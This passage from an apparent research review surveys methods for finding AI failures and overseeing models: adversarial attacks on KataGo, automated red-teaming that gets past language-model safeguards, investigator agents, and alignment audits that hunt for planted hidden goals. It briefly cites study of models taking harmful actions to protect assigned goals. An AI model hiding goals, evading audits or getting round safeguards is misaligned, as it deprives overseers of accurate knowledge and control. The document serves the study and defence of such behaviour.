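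Because the transformer also lost, the convolutional design can't be the whole explanation, but a lack of training examples still could be. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, KataGo has since adopted a transformer design and plays better. But better average play is little evidence that the attack with circular groups no longer works. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with the program's creator, still lists circular groups among what Go programs struggle with.

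Developers also train language models against automated attackers. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training attackers and defenders against each other made the defenders more robust on tests they had not trained on. The Go results suggest adding a harder test, in which a new attacker trains against the finished defender.

### Requests that image generators confuse

Many text-to-image programs first use CLIP to turn the prompt into a list of numbers. If two prompts with different meanings get nearly the same numbers, the program will draw nearly the same picture for both, and at least one will be wrong. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, used this to find likely failures without generating any pictures or knowing what the right ones would look like.

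The MultiMon system compared every pair of sentences in a collection. Among the pairs that a second text encoder rated as different in meaning, it kept the 150 that CLIP encoded most alike. GPT-4 then described what these pairs had in common and wrote new pairs of the same kind. From two collections, MultiMon identified 14 kinds of failure, including ignoring negation and confusing "a few" with "many".

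Two of the researchers then judged pictures from four image generators without knowing how MultiMon produced each pair of requests. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with about 20% of pairs from a version that started with random captions. The generators date from 2023 or earlier, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about current ones.

People had anticipated some of these failures, since earlier studies had found that CLIP largely ignores word order and that BERT may not encode negation. But when Tong and colleagues prompted language models to suggest failures without showing them the 150 pairs, their suggestions included only 2 of the 14. A language model is an imperfect substitute for a human tester, although it was trained on much of what people have written about such mistakes.

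The starting sentences also limited what MultiMon could find. It found confusions about time only when it started from a collection of photograph captions, and confusions about numbers only when it started from the other collection. The scorer was also imperfect. For example, CLIP encodes "a wind turbine at rest" and "a wind turbine in motion" alike, which is a mistake for a video but perhaps not for a still picture, where the two could look identical.

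### Investigator agents

Tong and colleagues credit Perez and colleagues (2022) with training one language model to find another's failures. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) developed this approach further in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. They gave ordinary prompts to a target model, Llama-3.1-8B, recorded its replies, and trained a second model, the investigator, to guess the prompt from the reply. The investigator then wrote several prompts for each desired reply, and further training favoured the prompts that made the target model more likely to give that reply.

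This training tended to settle on one trick, such as asking the target to repeat the text. Later rounds therefore penalised prompts similar to earlier ones, which pushed the investigator towards new strategies. When the goal was a type of reply rather than exact words, the system first wrote a suitable reply and then searched for a prompt that would produce it.

In one experiment, the researchers tried to make the target support 3,600 wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. For 85% of them, at least one of the investigator's 25 prompts succeeded. In another, the investigator elicited 81% of the behaviours that the researchers had extracted from a manual of mental disorders, such as describing intrusive thoughts and trying to suppress them with repetitive actions.

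The investigator had already succeeded on 82% of the misconceptions and 76% of the behaviours before the score-guided rounds began. Most of its success came from learning to infer prompts from replies and from having 25 attempts, rather than from those rounds.

People had chosen all of these targets in advance, so the search found unexpected prompts for failures that people already had in mind. It also counted some replies that many people wouldn't call failures. For the false belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten. The target model continued the story and described an enzyme in the vampire's saliva. This was a hallucination under the researchers' definition, though a reader might take it as fiction. The target model also judged its own replies, so a misunderstanding could affect both the reply and the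 score.

### Automated audits

In an automated audit, an agent investigates a model without knowing which behaviour to look for. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with a model, analyse data and examine the model's internal calculations. In one example, it suspected that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing. The researchers have used such agents to help audit Claude 4.

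An automated agent was tested on a model that a separate group of researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Under realistic conditions, a single agent identified the goal in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it became fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

Because people had planted the goal, this test measures how often an audit misses a goal that is there. At the miss rates found, a tester learns fairly little from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose the tester starts with a 50% belief that a model has a hidden goal, and an agent finds such goals 13% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the agent finds nothing, the probability falls only to 47% (0.87 / 1.87). With the combined agents, it would fall to 37% (0.58 / 1.58).

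These detection rates may not apply to other hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench* (2026), an agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and its success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model. Nobody knows whether flaws that arose by accident would be easier or harder to find than the planted ones.

### Human and automated testers on the same target

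In Go, the search found a weakness that years of human play had missed. But Go players had mostly been using KataGo to practise and analyse games, so this isn't a fair comparison between automated search and human testing. After the discovery, online players found more ring positions that KataGo's developer used in training.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares manual and automated attempts to get past safeguards in the same set of challenges. Automated attempts had a higher success rate on most challenges, while manual ones sometimes did better on challenges that required a creative approach. Success rates don't show whether the two groups solved the same challenges, because two groups that each solve half could solve the same half or opposite halves.

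*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reports that an automated system got past safeguards in 75% of cases using strategies that people had devised, 78% using strategies that the system had proposed, and either 82% or 86% using both (the paper gives both figures). If the combined version succeeded exactly where at least one of the others did, the successes of the two sets of strategies would overlap in roughly 71% of all cases (using the 82% figure) or 67% (using the 86% figure).

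| Which strategies work | If the combined rate is 82% | If the combined rate is 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 71% | 67% |
| Only those devised by people | 4% | 8% |
| Only those proposed by the system | 7% | 11% |
| Neither | 18% | 14% |

On these assumptions, the two kinds of strategy mostly worked in the same cases, so they overlapped far more than in Go. The estimate is crude because the combined version may have spread its attempts differently. It also compares only strategies carried out by a machine, and a human tester might have used them differently. People had also already specified what would count as a success, whereas nobody had told the Go adversary to look for rings.

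Even a direct comparison of human testers and automated methods can mislead. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that entrants in open competitions range from beginners to experts, so their average performance understates what the best human testers can do. Automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts, so the number of attempts before the first success isn't a fair measure either. Someone planning a test would learn more from the number of failures that only one method finds than from which method has the higher success rate.

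### From search results to failure rates

A single example can prove that a failure exists, but someone has to confirm it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) examined five disagreements over the verdicts of a language model acting as judge. In three of them, the judge had counted the tested model's polite request as a threat. Such errors matter more in an automated search, because a program that looks for high scores will also find inputs that the scorer misjudges.

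The share of searches that succeed is also much higher than the share of inputs that fail. Li and colleagues' investigator had 25 attempts at each misconception. If each prompt had the same independent chance of success, a 7.3% chance would be enough for it to succeed on 85% of the misconceptions (1 − 0.927²⁵ ≈ 0.85). Those prompts came from a model trained to cause failures, so users who ask ordinary questions about vampires may get false answers much less often.

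Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, have tried to get closer to measuring a failure rate. They train agents to write realistic prompts, and they calculate a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies show a given behaviour, according to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. To convert this bound into a failure rate in use, they would also need to know how often people write such prompts.

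Tong and colleagues point out that companies that run models for the public could start a search from their users' real requests, while outsiders have to rely on public collections of text. Failures found from real requests would be closer to actual use, and the company could count how many past requests resembled each one.

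## Human-written test suites and what can supplement them

A test suite is a fixed collection of inputs with known correct answers or required behaviour. Developers use suites to judge a model before release and compare it with other models. If the people who write a suite expect models to fail where people fail, they will fill it with items people find hard. This can make the measured failure rate too high or too low, depending on the model.

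### When a suite gives the wrong failure rate

As before, p(x) is how often input x occurs in use and f(x) is the model's failure rate on it. Let s(x) be the share of the suite that consists of x. The suite's failure rate is the sum of s(x) × f(x), and the true rate is the sum of p(x) × f(x). If every input in the suite also occurs in use, then

suite's failure rate − true failure rate = Cov(s(x)/p(x), f(x))

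The ratio s(x)/p(x) is 4 for an input four times as common in the suite as in use, and 0 for one the suite leaves out. The covariance is positive when the model tends to fail more on over-represented inputs than on others, and negative when it tends to fail less on them.

This holds because a covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Here each average weights inputs by p(x). The average of (s/p) × f is then the sum of s × f, which is the suite's failure rate. The average of s/p is the sum of s, which is 1, and the average of f is the true failure rate.

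In this invented example, the suite's author concentrated on inputs that are hard for people.

| Kind of input | Share of use | Share of suite | Failure rate | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for people | 20% | 80% | 2% | 4,000 |
| Ordinary and easy | 79.9% | 20% | 1% | 7,990 |
| Strange | 0.1% | 0% | 90% | 900 |

The suite gives a failure rate of 1.8%, higher than the true rate of about 1.3%. Yet it contains none of the strange inputs, which cause 7% of all failures, and few ordinary easy inputs, which cause 62% because they are so common.

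Suppose the developer now fixes every failure on the first two kinds of input. The suite's failure rate, which had overstated the risk, drops to 0% and understates it, because the model still fails 900 times per million uses.

A suite can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model fails on 3% of the hard inputs, 0.5% of the ordinary ones and 90% of the strange ones. Its users would see fewer failures than the original model's users (1.1% compared with 1.3%), but its failure rate on the suite would be 2.5%, which is higher than the original's.

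A tester who knows how common each kind of input is can correct part of the error by weighting each result by p(x)/s(x). In the example, this gives an estimate of 1.2%. The rest of the error comes from the strange inputs, and weighting can't correct it because the suite contains none of them.

### The rule of three

A perfect score on a small suite also doesn't rule out failures. By the rule of three, if a model passes n independent random trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A model with failure rate f passes all n trials with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. So a model that passes 300 trials could still fail about 1% of the time.

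The limit applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from. If an author chose the 300 items, a perfect score provides no information about inputs the author would not have chosen. Even 300 random requests from the example's users would have a 74% chance of including no strange input. The trials must also be independent, so 300 rewordings of ten questions provide much less evidence than 300 separate questions.

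### Checklists of simple abilities

One remedy is to make testers try things that seem too easy to test. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, introduced a grid for testing language software. Each row is an ability, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. Each column is a type of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses many simple items with known answers.
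- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one city's name with another, and expects the same output.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message about an airline shouldn't make a program rate the message as more positive.

Invariance and directional tests don't require the right answer for the original text, so testers can apply them to unlabelled messages from real users. For the simple items, testers write templates with gaps, and a program fills the gaps to produce many sentences.

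Ribeiro and colleagues used the grid to test commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive or negative. The services failed on items that few people would find hard. They misclassified between 90% and 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't," and changing a place name changed Google's classification of 20.8% of messages.

In one study, practitioners who used the grid wrote about twice as many tests as those who didn't, and found almost three times as many bugs. In another, the team behind a commercial service used it to find new bugs in a model they had already tested extensively. This is good evidence that testers overlook easy inputs and that a simple reminder like the grid can correct the habit.

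The models in these studies are very old, and the failure rates are for template-generated sentences, which customers may rarely write. People also choose the rows, and although the suggested ones include typing errors and synonyms, none would lead a tester to try a username that happens to be a glitch token.

### Writing tests against a live model

Testers can also find a model's failures by trial and error. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website where people try to write inputs that a model gets wrong but another person would get right. The writer sees the model's answer immediately and can try again, and other people check the successful attempts.

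One of the site's tasks was natural language inference, as in HANS, but with three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%. Models that scored over 90% on standard tests did not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds of examples collected this way.

The writers were looking for failures, so the covariance is positive by design, and these scores don't measure how often the models fail on ordinary sentences. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that many such examples may overemphasise rare events, and that writers may concentrate on a few weaknesses of one model. Kiela and colleagues tried to reduce this concentration by using two models with different designs in a later round. They accept the emphasis on rare events because they consider the worst case more important than the average.

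The method also gets harder to use as models improve. In the later rounds of the inference task, fewer than one in ten attempts by online workers produced a confirmed error. Writers produced more varied examples when they edited a sentence from a real product review than when they started from scratch.

Language models can write some of the tests. In AdaTest, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg introduced in 2022, a language model suggests tests similar to those that have already exposed failures, while a person discards the invalid ones and steers the topic. *Dynatask* (2022), which describes Dynabench's later development, mentions similar assistants that help people write examples. These tools can produce more tests for the same human effort, but the starting topics a person chooses limit what the tools can find, as in automated search.

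### Variants of the same item

A tester can find more failures without a new idea by varying the items already in a suite, as Kelly and colleagues did for *Humanity's First Exam*. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with IFEval, a suite of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

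Dong and colleagues used a language model to write nine variants of each prompt. Three reworded it, three added a compatible instruction, and three changed a detail of the task or the requirement. A second model screened out faulty variants. They then counted how often the model being tested satisfied both the original prompt and all nine variants.

GPT-5 satisfied 95.9% of the original prompts, but it satisfied all ten prompts in only 78.4% of the groups. Much of this drop comes from requiring success on all ten. If GPT-5 failed independently on 4.1% of all prompts, it would pass only 66% of the groups (0.959¹⁰), so the result doesn't show that the variants were harder for it. Testing only the original wording would still have missed most of the groups with failures, since the original prompts exposed a failure in about 22 of the 541 groups and the full sets exposed one in about 117.

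Testing models on prompt variants also changed their ranking. Among 26 open models, Gemma-3-IT-27B came 17th on the original prompts and 7th on complete groups. A developer choosing by scores on the original prompts might have rejected a model that handles different wordings better.

Some of the variants may be harder for people too. One changes "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", which is harder to satisfy because an answer can now be too long. In a clearer example from the researchers' pilot experiment, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" was enough to make the small model Qwen3-8B fail on many prompts, though people would consider the two limits equally easy.

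Variants of an existing test item work well for testing similar inputs, but they can't reveal failures on kinds of tasks that the original suite leaves out.

### Sampling from real use

Testers who draw inputs at random from real use don't have to think of them. In the earlier example, a random sample of 3,000 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one strange input. It would contain about 39 failures on average, roughly three of them on strange inputs, and would give a fair estimate of the true failure rate.

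The main obstacle is the labor of marking 3,000 answers to find those 39 failures. Ribeiro and colleagues say that developers rely on fixed datasets because testing in real use is expensive and slow. A new product also has no records to sample from, and later records leave out any task that people avoid giving the model because they expect it to fail.

A tester can check fewer requests by sampling suspicious ones more heavily and weighting each result by p(x)/s(x), where p(x) is the probability that request x occurs in use and s(x) is the probability of sampling it. The estimated failure rate stays unbiased as long as every request has some chance of selection. A good test-suite author also tries to focus on likely failures, but here the selection probabilities are known. The method saves work only if the tester can tell in advance which requests a model is likely to fail on.

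### Predicting failures from the demands of a question

People's general sense of difficulty combines several things. For example, ten simple additions that must all be right are harder than one, but they need no more mathematical skill. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) therefore rate different demands separately in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scoring guides, each with a scale from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A 19th score records how hard it is to guess the answer.

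A language model used the guides to score 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and trained a separate program for each model to predict its failures from a question's 19 scores. The idea is that a model will tend to fail when a question requires more of any one ability than the model has, even if its other abilities are sufficient.

They measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table compares the demand scores with two methods that use the question's text directly. One fine-tunes a language model on the text, and the other averages numerical representations of its words.

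| Questions used to test the predictor | Demand scores | Fine-tuned language model | Averaged word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Tasks left out of its training | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the demand scores were no better than the fine-tuned model at ranking questions by risk, but their advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. They were also better calibrated. On unfamiliar benchmarks, their predicted success rates differed from the actual rates by an average of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Each predictor based on demand scores took four seconds to train on a laptop processor, whereas the fine-tuned model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

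Prediction was less reliable for models that reason before answering. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the collection had too few questions hard enough for the best models. Current models are even stronger and usually reason, so 0.710 is probably the better guide to how well this version of the scales would work on them.

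The study didn't ask people to predict the models' failures or compare the scales with overall human difficulty, so it doesn't show that the scales beat human intuition. The scales are built from human ideas about what makes a question demanding, while the program learns the weight of each demand from the model's own results. All the questions came from existing benchmarks, so the scales' success on them is little evidence that they would predict failures on glitch tokens or adversarial examples.

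### Reading a model's activations before it answers

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) directly compared difficulty for language models with difficulty for people. They used problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, whose difficulty for people is known from secondary school students' results. They ran language models on the same problems and trained probes on the models' activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes a prompt. The probes used activations from after the model had received the problem but before it had written anything.

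For the open model gpt-oss-20b, the probes predicted failures better than the problems' difficulty for students did at low, medium and high reasoning effort. As effort increased, the correlation between the probes' estimates of difficulty for the model and the problems' difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. Human difficulty was therefore informative about this model, but less so when it reasoned more.

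The probes also became less accurate. Across three other collections of mathematics problems, their average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the share of problems the model solved rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. The size of this fall is uncertain because one collection had only 30 problems and the model got just two of them wrong at high effort, so a third of the average depends on how the probe ranked those two failures. But the decline seems real, because the probes' estimates of success rates also got worse on the much larger set of competition problems.

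Activations can help with other kinds of task. Dong and colleagues trained probes on 400 prompts to predict whether two small models would follow an instruction, and reached an AUROC of about 0.76. Predictions based on how much probability a model assigned to the prompt's wording were no better than guessing, so these models were not more reliable on prompts with familiar wording. The 0.76 may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose which layer to probe using results on the test prompts.

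Less is known about how well probes work on tasks they weren't trained on. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics would work on programming. They cite an earlier study in which a similar method transferred well between sets of factual questions but scored only about 0.6 to 0.7 on school mathematics. Probes also need access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial models.

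### Asking the model

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it will be right. When Dong and colleagues asked two models to rate their confidence before following an instruction, the ratings predicted success with AUROCs of 0.549 and 0.518, where 0.5 is chance. In Akimitsu's economics exam, models' ratings of each problem's difficulty were poor predictors of their own success.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate each answer on seven scales, including confidence, the effort the question took, and the model's ability to answer it. Effort and ability usually predicted failures better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, using the best scale for each model raised the AUROC by an average of 6.7 percentage points for commercial models and 8.9 for open ones. These gains are somewhat inflated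 because the researchers picked the best scale after seeing the results. However, effort did well so consistently that luck is unlikely to explain its advantage.

Those ratings came after the answers, too late to help a user decide whether to ask. In a separate test, models could decline a hard question before attempting it.

| Instruction | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, accuracy on questions answered | Gemini 3.0 Flash, accuracy on questions answered |
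|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | 28.2% | 52.4% |
| Decline if you wish | 32.2% | 52.5% |
| Consider your confidence first | 35.2% | 52.8% |
| Consider the effort first | 39.4% | 53.0% |
| Consider confidence, effort and ability first | 41.5% | 53.2% |

Claude avoided many questions it would have got wrong, though most of its answers were still wrong. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed. Its ratings contained some useful information, but it made little use of them when deciding whether to decline. Self-assessment therefore has to be tested separately for each model.

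How well the ratings predict failures also depends on the type of task. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that failures were easier to predict on questions that required recalling facts than on those requiring several steps of reasoning. The ratings needed no task-specific training, which is an advantage on unfamiliar tasks, but this difference suggests that they will be least dependable on complex work.

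Models' estimates of human difficulty are a poor substitute for measuring students' results or models' errors. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, more than 20 models received exam questions with the correct answers and estimated how hard each question would be for students. The estimates' correlation with students' results averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for medical questions to 0.41 for school mathematics. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1 (0.34 against 0.44). The estimates also predicted the models' own errors hardly better than guessing. A developer who asks a model to sort test questions by difficulty may therefore get an order that doesn't match students' results or the model's errors.

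### When human labels are more stable

Some evidence favours human measures of difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict two kinds of difficulty label, one based on people's results on competition mathematics and the other on language models' results on school mathematics. The best probes' estimates correlated at 0.88 with the human labels but only 0.58 with the model-based ones.

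Lugoloobi and Russell then trained a small model further on mathematics. As it improved, probes for the human labels stayed about as accurate or got better, while probes for the model-based labels lost up to half of their accuracy in some layers. They conclude that human labels provide a stable signal and that labels based on models' performance become misaligned as models improve.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because the two kinds of label came from different sets of problems. School problems may vary less in difficulty, or the model-based labels may be noisier. The model-based labels also came from other models, so they didn't measure what was hard for the model being trained.

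The 2026 study by Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues avoids both problems by comparing human difficulty with each model's own success rate on the same competition problems. Human difficulty was again easier to recover from the activations, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. Yet probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better, which shows that a label can be stable and easy to recover without being the best predictor of a model's errors.

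Students' results are still useful for comparing models over several years, because they provide a scale that doesn't change with each release. To find out where the latest model fails, however, a developer has to take new measurements on that model.

### Deciding what counts as a failure and which failures matter

All of these predictors depend on answers marked right or wrong, and people decide how to mark them. In the CheckList experiments, a version of BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." It had learned from texts labelled only as positive or negative, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted its output as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. With a wider range, some of those failures would have counted as successes. Another decision is what to check. IFEval's program checks whether a blog post about sleep is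 long enough, but not whether the advice is good, so a model could get full marks for a useless post.

Judging whether a statement is hateful can require expertise, because the answer can depend on who is speaking and in what context. For Dynabench's hate speech task, Kiela and colleagues therefore hired and trained analysts instead of using online workers. Confirming the results of an automated search for hateful statements would require the same expertise.

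People also have to decide how much each failure matters. If c(x) is the harm caused by a failure on input x, the expected harm per use is the sum of p(x) × f(x) × c(x). In the example at the start of this section, strange inputs cause 7% of failures. If each of those failures did 100 times as much harm as any other, they would cause 88% of the total harm, and a developer should work on them first. Developers can estimate f(x) by testing the model and p(x) from records of use, but setting c(x) requires someone who knows what users do with the answers and how wrong answers affect them.

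## Human oversight when models fail on easy-looking inputs

Even a well-tested model makes some mistakes in use, so organisations often ask people to check its outputs. An overseer who can't check everything has to choose which outputs to check and then recognise any errors in them. An overseer who expects the model to fail where people fail may check the wrong outputs, but an error on an input that people find easy is often obvious to anyone who checks it.

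### Choosing what to check

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and an overseer has time to check 200. The overseer picks the 200 whose inputs look hardest.

If a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, an overseer might check only the 200 outputs whose inputs look hardest. If 60% of the errors are among those 200, the overseer can catch up to 30. If errors are unrelated to apparent difficulty, the 200 will contain about 10 errors, the same as a random sample of 200. If only 10% of the errors are there, the overseer can catch at most 5, half as many as with a random sample.

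The check is also misleading when the 200 hardest-looking outputs contain only 5 errors. The other 800 contain 45 errors, a rate of 5.6%, but the overseer sees only the 2.5% rate among the checked outputs and may conclude that the easier-looking ones are even safer.

Choosing the hardest-looking outputs for review is safer when they all come from one task than when they come from several, because human difficulty predicts model errors better within a task than across tasks. People tend to expect models to struggle with what humans find hard, a habit called human projection, which suggests that many overseers would choose these outputs without being told to.

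### Recognising a wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues, who measured difficulty concordance in 32 older models, also tested how well people check answers. Participants, mostly non-experts recruited online, judged whether a model's output was correct, incorrect or not really an answer, or said they were unsure. The most dangerous mistake was to accept a wrong answer as correct.

Participants could tell which questions were hard, but this did not help them check the answers. They did not reject more answers as the questions got harder, and they often accepted wrong answers to hard questions. Easy questions were not generally safe either, because participants accepted few enough wrong answers for safe use only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams.

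How hard an answer is to check matters separately from how hard the question is to solve. Anagrams can be hard to solve, but anyone can check a solution by comparing the letters. Another task asked for the largest city within 98 km of Altea, in Spain, and someone who doesn't know the area can't tell from the answer whether it is right.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge from an answer's wording whether it is right. They measured the confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. They then showed 122 people the questions with the models' explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

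The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. People's confidence scored 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. In a further experiment with 179 people, longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so overruling the model slightly reduced accuracy.

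Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models were often unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Because most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, the study shows how little non-experts learn from a fluent explanation, but not how well a specialist with time and reference books would do.

### Consultants who did worse with GPT-4

Specialists working in their own field can also be misled. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They gave about half of them a business case and asked them to recommend the brand with the most potential for growth. The case's spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed, but notes from interviews with company staff contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4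 would get it wrong without careful guidance.

| Group | Right answer | Average time | Coherence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training in how to prompt it | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Graders who did not know the right answer scored the recommendations for coherence. Even among consultants who got the case wrong, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would have had less warning of an error when the consultant had used GPT-4.

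The group trained to use GPT-4 did worse than the group given GPT-4 without training, though this difference is less certain (p = 0.08). The training may have made people trust GPT-4 more.

Consultants with access to GPT-4 worked faster and produced better answers on a separate set of 18 product-development tasks that suited the model. The researchers had designed these tasks and the business case to be similarly complex, so apparent difficulty gave the consultants little help in deciding when to rely on GPT-4. But the business case is a single task chosen because GPT-4 failed on it, so the result doesn't show how often consultants would encounter such tasks. The model also dates from April 2023, and a current one might well solve the case.

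### Expert reviewers

Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

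*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect. Pathology experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, making an initial estimate before they saw AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right judgement with a wrong one. Those 38 make up about 7% of all assessments, but the AI's advice was right in some of the 560, so the rate must be higher among assessments where it was wrong. Making their own estimate first may have protected the experts, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

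*EduPanel* (2026) measured recognition more directly. Researchers planted errors in the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos and asked experts to verify it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. At these rates, an overseer who checked all 1,000 outputs in the earlier example would catch 22 of the 50 errors and wrongly object to 95 correct outputs. An overseer who checked only the 200 hardest-looking outputs would catch about 13 errors, in the favourable case where those outputs contain 30.

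AI can still help doctors make better diagnoses. *AI Consilium* (2026), which introduces a test of AI second opinions in medicine, cites a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or the second opinion. But doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, as they should have if they reliably caught its errors and kept its right answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

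### When an easy question has an easily checked answer

Failures on easy-looking inputs are arguably less dangerous than they seem, because people can catch them quickly. Anyone looking at the picture of coffee mugs can count the four without steam in a few seconds and notice a wrong count, whereas an expert might need hours to find a wrong step in a graduate-level proof.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

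Outputs that are easy to check can be worth checking even where errors are rare. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and apparent difficulty is a good guide to where the errors are, so the 200 hardest-looking outputs contain 30 of them. Each of those 200 outputs takes ten minutes to check, and the overseer recognises 40% of the errors. The other 800 take one minute each, and the overseer recognises 90%. Checking the hard-looking outputs would take 33 hours and catch 12 errors, while checking the easy-looking ones would take 13 hours and catch 18.

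These numbers are invented, but the calculation applies generally. The number of errors an overseer can expect to catch per minute is

failure rate × chance of recognising an error ÷ minutes per check

This is 0.006 for the hard-looking outputs (0.15 × 0.4 / 10) and 0.0225 for the easy-looking ones (0.025 × 0.9 / 1). An overseer who considers only the failure rate would wrongly start with the hard-looking outputs. But those outputs could still deserve priority if an undetected error on a hard problem does much more harm.

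The argument holds only if someone checks the outputs, and many systems process far more inputs than people can review. The reviewer also needs to see the input. Anyone can check a meeting date in a summary, but only by opening the document that the summary was meant to save them from reading. Reviewers may also pay less attention when most outputs are correct. In the example, a reviewer of easy-looking outputs sees 39 correct ones for every error, and the radiologists had seen only ten correct suggestions before wrong ones began to mislead them.

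### Training on labels for easy questions

People also oversee models by supplying the answers, or labels, used in training. For the hardest questions, those labels may be unreliable. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, note that people with or studying for PhDs can get as many as 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong. One proposed solution is to train a model on easy questions, which people can label correctly, and rely on what it learns to carry over to hard ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalization.

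Hase and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy ones (E), after training on hard ones (H), and with no such training (U). The share of the possible improvement that easy training achieves is

(E − U) / (H − U)

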